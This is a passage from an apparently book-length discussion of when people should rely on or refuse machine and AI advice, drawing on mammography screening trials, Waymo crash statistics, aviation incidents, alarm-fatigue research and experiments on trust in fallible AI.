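Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. The AI sorted mammograms by whether they needed one radiologist or two, and it helped the radiologists detect cancers.

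Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it (p = 0.031), or about 67 more per 1,000 cancers. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The total in each group includes "interval cancers", which screening missed and which were found before the next round or within two years.

Since the false alarm rates are equal, the right-hand side of Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion is zero. AI support is then better as long as missing a cancer does some harm, however that harm compares with the harm of a false alarm. A hospital that wanted to refuse AI support would have to argue that the cancers missed with it are worse than those missed without it. There was no sign of that in the trial, where the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers, compared with 89 in the other group, and 38 larger or more advanced ones, compared with 48.

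These results also account for some of the over-trust that worries critics of medical AI. The Swedish radiologists may have deferred to bad suggestions, as radiologists did in the rigged mammogram experiment, but the trial measured their performance with the AI, so its figures include any cancers they missed for that reason.

A clinic using this system might learn that the system missed a cancer. The trial's rates imply that AI-supported screening missed about 82 of 420 cancers. One more miss would raise its miss rate from 19.5% to 19.7%, still below the 26.2% for the two radiologists who would replace it. If the clinic's staff gave the trial full weight, they would return to the old method only after about 38 missed cancers in a row. They could reasonably act much sooner if something had changed, such as the clinic's scanners or the AI model.

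The figure of 67 is less impressive as a measure of health than of detection. According to the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, screening in the Swedish trial detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 14 per 10,000. Interval cancers fell by only about two per 10,000, from 17.6 to 15.5, and chance could explain that difference. So most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI.

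Finding these cancers early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman. Doctors call this over-detection, and it can lead to treatment that does only harm. A false alarm rate doesn't include over-detection, because the cancer is real. Over-detection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since AI support improved the detection of invasive cancers but not of in-situ cancers. In-situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless.

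Results have differed elsewhere. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which replacing one of two radiologists with AI found about 4% more cancers, and a Korean study in which single radiologists found 13.8% more with AI than without. The review pools these results with those of the Swedish trial but advises against using the pooled figure, because the three studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark's national programme was associated with a rise in detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens and a fall in false positives from 2.39% to 1.63%. If the AI caused both changes, refusing it would have meant more missed cancers and more false positives.

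### Driverless cars

The robotaxi company Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles that its cars had driven without a human at the wheel by the end of June 2026. It counted crashes regardless of who was at fault, and found that its cars were involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. For crashes that caused serious injury or death, the reduction was 95%.

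Waymo produced these figures itself, and it has an obvious interest in them. They compare its cars with an average human driver covering the same distance in the same five metropolitan areas. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. The study counted crashes serious enough to report to the police and found 68% fewer per mile across four cities, although Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' in Austin. The two studies count different crashes in different years, so the gap between 68% and 82% doesn't mean that either is wrong.

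If Waymo's figures are right, replacing 10 million of its miles with average human driving would lead to about 31 more injury crashes. If the true reduction were half as large, there would be about 15 more. The actual effect depends on how people travel instead, since some will take a train and others will drive home drunk. Waymo's crash rate is 18% of the human benchmark, so refusing its cars prevents injuries only if the alternative is more than 82% safer than the average driver.

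On freeways the evidence is much weaker. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from them, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones and that one had tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, its second freeway pause of the year. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. By the end of November, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix.

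Waymo's safety claim and the ban can both be right, although the headline of Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, treats them as contradictory. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page says its human benchmarks are for surface streets. If that is still true, the 82% figure doesn't measure how its cars compare with human drivers on freeways, where a car that enters a work zone may hit someone at high speed. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance, and that catastrophic crashes are too rare for the data to show much about them.

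The regulator's response was narrower than the one-failure rule. It withdrew permission for the kind of road where the failures had happened but left the cars on city streets, where they had a long record. Repeated failures of one kind are also a strong reason to act, because the whole fleet runs similar software and another car is likely to make the same mistake at the next work zone. A ban on all driverless rides would have been much harder to defend, because it would have sent passengers back to human drivers on the streets where the evidence against human drivers is strongest.

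### Alarms and all-clears

A machine's alarms and its all-clears have separate cost ratios, as in the baggage screener's case. Let *M* be how much more a person loses by ignoring a real danger than by taking a precaution, and let *F* be how much she loses by taking a needless precaution.

| Message | Loss from misplaced trust | Loss from misplaced distrust | Refuse if the chance of error exceeds |
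|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | *F* | *M* | *M*/(*M* + *F*) |
| All-clear | *M* | *F* | *F*/(*M* + *F*) |

If ignoring a danger is 100 times as bad as taking a needless precaution, a user should ignore an alarm only if it is more than 99% likely to be false, but should doubt an all-clear that is more than 1% likely to be wrong. These two thresholds add up to 100% whatever the ratio of harms.

Based on the Swedish screening figures, for every 1,000 women, AI-supported screening would recall about six who had cancer and 15 who didn't. About 70% of recalls would therefore be false alarms, but only about one all-clear in 630 (0.16%) would be wrong. A woman who considers a missed cancer 100 times as bad as a needless follow-up should want a follow-up whenever her chance of cancer is above about 1%. She should therefore attend every recall, even though most are false alarms, and accept an all-clear.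 If she considered a missed cancer 1,000 times as bad, her threshold would fall to about 0.1%, and she would want a second look after an all-clear too.

Error management theory doesn't support distrusting machines in general. Under Nesse's smoke detector principle, people should act on weak signs of danger, and a machine's alarm is such a sign, just as a rustle in the grass is. The theory therefore supports obeying alarms and double-checking all-clears. By this standard, someone who ignores a machine altogether after it fails is right not to rely on its all-clears but wrong to ignore its alarms.

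Refusing a true alarm can be fatal, as it was in a midair collision over Überlingen in southern Germany. Sheridan and Nadler (2006) summarise the case in *A Review of Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*. On the night of July 1, 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev passenger jet were approaching each other. A Swiss air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend. The collision-avoidance system on board then told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's pilot obeyed the controller and the Boeing's crew obeyed the system, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on board died.

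The pilot's fallback, the controller, was much worse than it must have seemed. He was working alone and watching two radar displays while the main radar system was out for maintenance. Controllers in Germany noticed the danger and tried to phone him, but the telephone didn't work. The automated system sent its instructions only to the pilots, so the controller didn't know he was contradicting it.

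The case also shows that refusing a system's advice can be more dangerous when other people rely on it. The system gave the two crews opposite instructions that would have moved the aircraft apart if both had obeyed. Once the Boeing's crew did, the Tupolev's pilot could no longer treat the advice as one opinion among several, because the other crew was already acting on the assumption that he would climb. Nothing in Sheridan and Nadler's account suggests that he had seen the system fail before, so his choice shows the damage misplaced distrust can do, but it is not an example of distrust after a failure.

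Obeying a machine in an emergency can also be a mistake. Sheridan and Nadler conclude that crews have caused disasters both by switching automation off and by leaving it on. In 2004 a Malaysia Airlines jet suddenly climbed 3,000 feet because defective software was supplying false speed and acceleration data. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and, after a steep dive and another climb, regained control. The asymmetry that favours obeying alarms doesn't apply to an autopilot steering on bad data, because it is controlling the plane rather than giving a warning.

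### When people stop listening

Alarms for rare dangers are often false even when the equipment is good. If a danger is present in one case in 1,000, a detector that catches 99% of dangers and gives a false alarm in only 1% of harmless cases will still give about ten false alarms for every true one. Designers usually accept this because a detector set to sound less often would miss more dangers. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* warns that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the machine's advice, so that they do no better with it than without it.

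Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied how people respond to alarms in four experiments with 256 people, who did a quality-control task with an alarm while keeping up with other work. Between 10% and 90% of alarms were true, depending on the group. When people couldn't check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left a significant number unanswered. Letting them check alarms against other information greatly reduced this, even when checking took more effort. The amount of other work also made a difference.

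Someone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had switched off the general safety alarm so that false alarms wouldn't wake people at 3 a.m. In 2010, a gas blowout on the rig killed 11 workers. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, say that the silenced alarm may have added to the death toll. Tired workers are dangerous on a rig, but the harm from lost sleep is very small compared with the harm from missing a warning about an explosion, so a crew could sensibly put up with hundreds of false alarms for each true one.

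Ignoring a warning can still be the right decision. Ugarov and colleagues give a formula for what a warning is worth, and with the payoffs from their experiment it works as follows. A person can pay $5 to protect herself against a loss of $20. If the chance of the loss is 10%, going without protection costs $2 on average, so without a warning she should take the risk. Suppose a warning sounds for 90% of real dangers and 10% of harmless cases. If she follows it, she can expect to lose $1.10:

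- 45 cents for protection when the danger is real
- 45 cents for protection when it isn't
- 20 cents for dangers that the warning misses

The warning is worth 90 cents to her. If it sounded for 30% of harmless cases, needless protection would cost her $1.35 and her expected loss would be $2, the same as without the warning, so it would be worth nothing. A quarter of the warnings would be true, and protection costs a quarter of the loss, so she would gain nothing by responding. But if the danger would cost her $100, the warning with the 30% false-alarm rate would be worth $2.20, because without it she would buy protection every time.

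People don't seem to make this distinction well. Ugarov and colleagues asked 207 people how much they would pay for warnings with different error rates. They offered too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. They gave too little weight to the cost of false alarms when the danger was unlikely, and to the cost of misses when it was likely. The results fit best with a rule of thumb that treats both errors as the same. A person who thinks that way has only one level of trust to adjust, so false alarms will also make her doubt the machine when it is silent, and misses will make her doubt its alarms.

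### Whose losses count

Disputes over screening guidelines show that people with the same evidence can disagree about which mistake is worse. Ugarov and colleagues note that American expert groups often dispute the official recommendations, largely because they weigh late detection against needless treatment differently. Patients may favour detection more than doctors do. In a survey that Ugarov and colleagues cite, 73% of Americans preferred a free full-body scan to $1,000 in cash, although physicians don't recommend such scans for healthy people.

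Suppose an AI flags a mammogram and the radiologist, who sees nothing wrong, puts the chance of cancer at 3%. She can recall the patient for more tests or dismiss the flag. Suppose also that each party counts a needless recall as one unit of harm.

| Whose losses | How bad a missed cancer is | Recall if the chance of cancer exceeds | Decision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient | 100 | 1.0% | Recall |
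| The health service | 20 | 4.8% | Dismiss |
| A radiologist who fears a lawsuit | 200 | 0.5% | Recall |
| A radiologist whose managers watch her recall rate | 5 | 16.7% | Dismiss |

These numbers are invented, but the conflict is real. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, points out that a false positive can cause a woman anxiety and cost the health system money for procedures she didn't need. The radiologist bears neither burden, but she risks blame, and that risk depends on what the record will show. Liability usually makes doctors warier of following AI than of ignoring it, but a saved warning could reverse that, because a lawyer could later show the court that the AI had marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed it.

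Refusing AI also puts a strain on a health service that no single patient would notice. According to the German study, screening programmes are short of radiologists just as new guidelines extend screening to more age groups. In the Swedish trial, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44%. A service that returned to two radiologists for every image would have to find those hours elsewhere, perhaps by making other patients wait. Even if AI found no extra cancers, refusing it could therefore be the worse choice for the service, while a woman who already has her appointment might see no advantage in it.

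A regulator is likely to be blamed if a driverless car it approved kills someone. If it bans the cars and a human driver kills someone a robotaxi would have avoided, nobody can tell that the ban led to that death. The regulator's own cost ratio is therefore higher than the public's. Waymo's is probably lower, because it loses fares whenever its cars are off the road, while other people suffer many of the injuries from its crashes. Neither can simply substitute its own losses for the public's.

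An employer can create the same problem by blaming people for following a good system. The operator in the milk example was right to start cleaning whenever the alert sounded, so *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* puts his share of responsibility for the outcome at zero. If his managers blame him for the rare spoiled batch but never mention the time he spends on inspections, it is in his interest to inspect every container. When he already agrees with the alert, each inspection costs the company about 750 shekels and prevents an expected loss of about 0.15 shekels.

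## What does one-sided distrust gain and lose over repeated use?

An operator who inspects every milk container is more cautious than necessary, but each time he learns whether the alert was right. Someone who refuses a machine's advice often learns nothing. She avoids some bad advice and misses some good advice, and after a hundred refusals she may not know which was more common.

### When warnings help

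Distrust is most useful to people who could do the job well on their own. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments in which participants judged whether pictures of cells showed a made-up disease. The rule was simple. In one version, a sample with more dark cells than light was positive. A simulated AI suggested labels for the first 60 pictures and got ten wrong, always those with one particular mix of dark and light cells. Participants then classified 25 more pictures without the AI.

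Of the 175 students in Experiment 1, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. Experiments 2 (198 people) and 3 (243 people) tested a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. Experiment 3 also had a group that never used the AI.

| Group | Errors on pictures the AI got wrong | Errors on similar pictures, AI off |
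|---|---|---|
| 1: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1: told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1: told nothing | 29% | 19% |
| 2: warned | 17% | 14% |
| 2: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| 3: warned | 32% | 15% |
| 3: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Reading about the AI's errors helped in the first two experiments, although in Experiment 1 the difference was significant only in the later part of the AI-assisted task. In Experiment 3, this warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. After it was turned off, unwarned participants did significantly worse than people who had never used it, but warned participants did not.

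These warnings did almost no harm, because participants could see the right answer for themselves. In Experiment 3, people without the AI made about two mistakes in the first 60 pictures. People with it made nearly four, whether or not they were warned, so they would have done better to refuse it altogether.

The students' estimates of the AI's error rate don't explain who did well. At the end of Experiment 1, those who had been told nothing estimated it at 22%, closest to the true figure of 17%, yet they made the most mistakes. Those told that 80% of its advice was correct gave the highest estimate, 35%, but did not do significantly better than the uninformed group. Vicente and Matute also expected people to resist the AI more when it missed the disease than when it raised a false alarm. They found no significant difference, perhaps because participants did not consider one mistake worse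 than the other.

Results were less encouraging on harder tasks. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, ran four experiments with 131 people. Participants either sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out from examples or tried to tell real pictures from AI-generated ones. They did the task alone in one session and with advice that supposedly came from an AI in another. All heard that the AI was very good but made some errors. One group also heard that human intuition was a useful guide to those errors, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

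Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, a signal detection measure of how well someone tells two categories apart, where zero means guessing. Advice raised d′ by 0.89 in the neutral group and 0.85 in the cautious group. The cautious group gained 0.13 less than the neutral group from correct advice and lost 0.07 less from wrong advice, though the second difference could be due to chance. Only one of the four experiments showed any overall benefit from the instruction.

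The contrast is most likely due to how well people can do the task without the advice. People who can judge a tissue sample by eye need only a reminder to look, but suspicion doesn't give someone who is unsure whether a face is real a good way to pick out the wrong advice, so they reject some of the right advice too. Participants may also have forgotten the instruction, since they received it only before they started. Peters and Scharlau cite another study in which a disclaimer that stayed on screen throughout did reduce over-reliance.

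### Teams that muted their AI

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied a stronger form of distrust, in which people could silence a machine. They ran a quiz tournament for 23 experienced players in nine teams. Each team picked two AI teammates at a time from a pool of 16. In one part of each game, any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it. A right answer earned 10 points, but a wrong one given before the question ended lost 5 and shut the whole team out of that question. Between questions, teams could mute an AI, which kept it from interrupting for the rest of the game.

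Some teams used the option to mute an AI much like the one-failure rule. When a question began with a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that AI.

Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and that they captured 79% of the gain available to a team with perfect foresight. Most mutings (73%) came too late, while 18% came too early, by about ten questions in a game of 20. One strong team lost points by muting too readily. The question writers had designed the questions around known weaknesses of AI, so muting probably helped more here than it would elsewhere.

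In the other part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw what its two AIs suggested, and then gave a final answer. In 3.9% of 998 chances for help, teams started out wrong and failed to adopt a correct AI answer. In 1.7% of the 666 cases where they started out right, they switched to a wrong answer. That makes about 39 errors of distrust and 11 of trust. Comparing the percentages alone would understate this difference, because they are shares of different totals.

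Every answer was worth 10 points, so the teams lost roughly 390 points through misplaced distrust (39 missed chances) and 110 through misplaced trust (11 bad switches). The counts are approximate because the two totals add up to more than the 1,440 decisions in the data. If each bad switch had lost four times as many points as a missed chance, misplaced trust would have lost the teams more points overall. Comparing the two errors therefore requires the number of each and the points lost per error, and the percentages include neither.

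The totals also don't prove that the teams should have been more trusting. In about 20 of the 39 missed chances, one of the two AIs had backed the team's wrong answer, so those misses came as much from siding with a bad adviser as from doubting a good one. A team that switched more readily would also have made more bad switches.

The same arithmetic applies to *What is Human in Judgment?*, where the two error rates do appear to have the same denominator. Across its military and public samples, participants rejected correct advice 947 times and followed wrong advice 163 times. Misplaced distrust therefore did more total harm unless each case of misplaced trust was at least 5.8 times as harmful.

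### What a refusal hides

Muted AIs still showed their suggestions in the second part of the game, so a team could keep judging an AI it had muted. People who stop using a system usually can't do this, like De Lara's walker once he began taking the detour around the snakes. People who overrate a system keep using it and tend to run into its errors, so the mistaken opinions that last are mostly the unfairly low ones.

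Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burnt by a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones as well. It can occur even when people don't dislike machines and when too much trust and too little do equal harm. Suppose 1,000 people try a system that is wrong 10% of the time, and each gives it up if it fails three or more times in the first ten uses. About 70 of them will quit by chance, having seen it fail 32% of the time on average, and will get no further experience with it to correct that impression. About 350 others will see no failures in their first ten uses and may think the system is perfect, but almost all of them will see it fail within the next 90. If everyone believes the failure rate they have seen, the average estimate once the remaining users reach 100 uses will be 11.4%, even though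 each person's first ten uses were a fair sample.

Using an option less after it disappoints, instead of giving it up, doesn't fully remove the bias towards pessimism, as Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*. People who think poorly of an option use it less, so their opinion rests on fewer new cases than a good opinion would.

The psychologists Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning found the same pattern in people's trust in one another. In experiments published in 2010, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in a game played for money. They greatly underestimated how many were trustworthy. Participants who learned how every stranger had behaved became less cynical than those who learned only about the strangers they had trusted. When people in the second group refused to trust an honest person, they missed a chance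 to win money and didn't find out about their mistake.

### A doctor who may never learn

A person who keeps consulting a machine can also fail to learn how good it is. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, modelled a decision-maker such as a doctor choosing whether to order biopsies. She has her own reading of each case and a machine's recommendation, but doesn't know whether the machine is better than she is. She orders a biopsy if the chance of disease seems high enough. She revises her opinion of the machine only after a biopsy, because only a biopsy shows which of them was right.

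An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose a better machine would flag 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, while a worse one would flag 80% and 20%. The doctor's own accuracy is halfway between the two. One patient in ten has the disease, and the doctor orders a biopsy if she thinks the chance of disease is above 10%.

Each correct result from the machine multiplies the odds that it is the better kind by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Each error halves them, since 0.1/0.2 is 0.5, so it takes about six correct results to make up for one error. If the machine is the better kind, then out of 1,000 patients it flags 90 who have the disease and 90 who don't. A doctor who follows it orders those 180 biopsies and sees one error for every correct result, so she comes to distrust it. She doesn't biopsy the other 820 patients, so she never sees that the machine cleared 810 of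 them correctly and missed only ten, which would more than restore her trust.

As her trust falls, she goes back to using her own reading to decide who has a biopsy, so the results test the machine's all-clears as well as its alarms. She sees it get nine cases right for every one it gets wrong, and her trust recovers until she starts following it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that these swings never end if the disease is rare enough, which with the numbers here means that fewer than about 40% of patients have it.

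The doctor can also make the opposite mistake when most patients have the disease. Even if the machine is worse than she is, its alarms are then mostly right, and she may come to believe, wrongly and permanently, that it is better. In the example, this can happen if more than about 60% of patients have the disease. Continued use therefore doesn't always expose a bad system. Moderate mistrust doesn't prevent these failures either, since they also occur in a version of the model where the doctor gives extra weight to her own judgement.

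ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where both researchers work, presents their model as an alternative to the idea that people overrule algorithms because they inherently mistrust them. The model plausibly explains some behaviour at work, but it can't explain the 2015 forecasting experiments, where people who watched the algorithm make forecasts got complete feedback on it.

The doctor's problem also has a partly statistical solution. She goes wrong by treating the biopsied patients as if they were all the patients. Half of the better machine's alarms are true, compared with about 31% of the worse machine's, so if she knew what to expect from each kind, she could tell which one she had from the share of positive biopsies. Alternatively, she could decide every case by her own reading for a while and compare the machine's advice with the biopsy results. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that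 she would eventually learn which kind of machine she has, whether it is the better or the worse. Until then, she forgoes the benefit of a better machine's advice.

### Distrust that outlives its cause

A mistaken opinion of a machine does more damage when the machine is improving. A human colleague's abilities usually change slowly, but some AI products get a new model several times a year, so a judgement that was correct in January can be badly wrong by June.

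Suppose a system is wrong 20% of the time, and its user loses 10 units when she wrongly trusts it and 1 when she wrongly distrusts it. She is right to refuse it. An update then cuts its error rate to 3%. Relying on it would now lose her an average of 0.3 units each time, while refusing it loses her 0.97. If she keeps refusing it, she loses an average of 67 more units over the next hundred occasions than if she relied on it, and if she never looks at its output, she won't notice any difference from the hundred before.

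Peters and Scharlau's experiments give some idea of how people respond when accuracy recovers. Their supposed AI was right 90% of the time at first. Its accuracy then fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, and returned to 90% for the last third of the session. Participants' trust did not fall noticeably after the drop to 75%, but it had fallen by the time accuracy reached 45%. Trust did not clearly recover when the advice improved.

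Their behaviour did recover. Average d′ was 2.0 before the bad stretch, about 1.35 during it and 2.0 again afterwards, and people said they were using the advice as much as at the start. Their lowered opinion of the AI apparently did them little harm. But the advice appeared with every picture, whatever they thought of it. People who cancel their subscription to an AI don't see it improve, so these experiments probably understate how long distrust can keep people away from a system that has got better.

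Evidence about an AI's reliability can go out of date quickly. The AI teammates in the quiz tournament ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which much stronger models have since overtaken. A player who learned there to mute AI on music questions was right about those systems, but she would need new evidence before doing the same with a current one.

### Testing on cases with known answers

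The safest way to get new evidence is to run the system on old cases with known answers, because its mistakes then harm nobody. An accountant can give it last year's invoices, and a radiologist can give it mammograms from women whose later health is on record.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how much the person still expects to use the system. If the user in the last example has 200 occasions left and sees a one-in-four chance of an improvement like the one described, finding out is worth up to 0.25 × 200 × 0.67, or about 34 units. She should run the test if she would lose less than that by running it.

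The number of cases she needs depends on the error rate she has to rule out. If a system is wrong with probability *e* in each case, independently of the others, the chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of 60 correct answers in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. A perfect score on 60 cases therefore lets her say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%. Solving (1 − e)ⁿ ≤ 0.05 for *n* gives the number of cases for any reliance threshold:

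| Cost ratio | Reliance threshold | Cases needed without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 17 |
| 15 | 6.25% | 47 |
| 19 | 5% | 59 |
| 100 | 1% | 302 |

At high cost ratios, the number of cases required is about three times the ratio. This is more than a user needs if she starts from a uniform prior and wants only the lower expected loss. At a cost ratio of 15, she could begin relying on the system after 15 successes instead of 47. But since errors in the test do no harm, the extra cases take only her time.

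Insisting on a perfect score can reproduce the original problem by making a user reject a very good system. A system that is wrong only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 60 cases. A user can allow for a few errors by running a longer test. To rule out an error rate of 5% with the same confidence, she needs 93 cases if she allows one error and 124 if she allows two. The 1% system passes the 124-case test about 87% of the time. She has to set the test's length and the number of permitted errors beforehand, because someone who keeps retesting until the system passes will eventually accept a bad one.

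The choice of cases matters as much as their number. If a hospital's archive has confirmed answers only for patients who had biopsies, a test on those patients repeats the doctor's mistake in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model. The test should also include people who had no biopsy and stayed healthy for years. The radiologist should count misses and false alarms separately. To show that a system misses fewer than 5% of cancers, she needs to test it on 59 known cancers and find no misses. If one woman in 150 has cancer, a random sample would need almost 9,000 women to contain that many, so she should deliberately select cancers from the archive. She should also prefer cases that the developer could not have used in training, since a system may do well on training cases only because their answers were in its training data.

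An explanation of how the system works is a poor substitute for seeing its results. *Algorithmic advice as a credence good* reports an experiment in which explaining the algorithm helped participants recognise its bias but made their decisions worse. Showing them the correct answer after every round made their decisions better. Economists use "credence good" for something whose quality buyers can't judge even after they have used it.

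For the most dangerous tasks, a person could never check enough cases by hand. The company whose database agent had a cost ratio of 2,500 would need to see the agent complete about 7,500 tasks without a destructive error before trusting it with unprotected live data. The company could run those tasks automatically on a copy of the database and rerun them whenever the developer changed the model.
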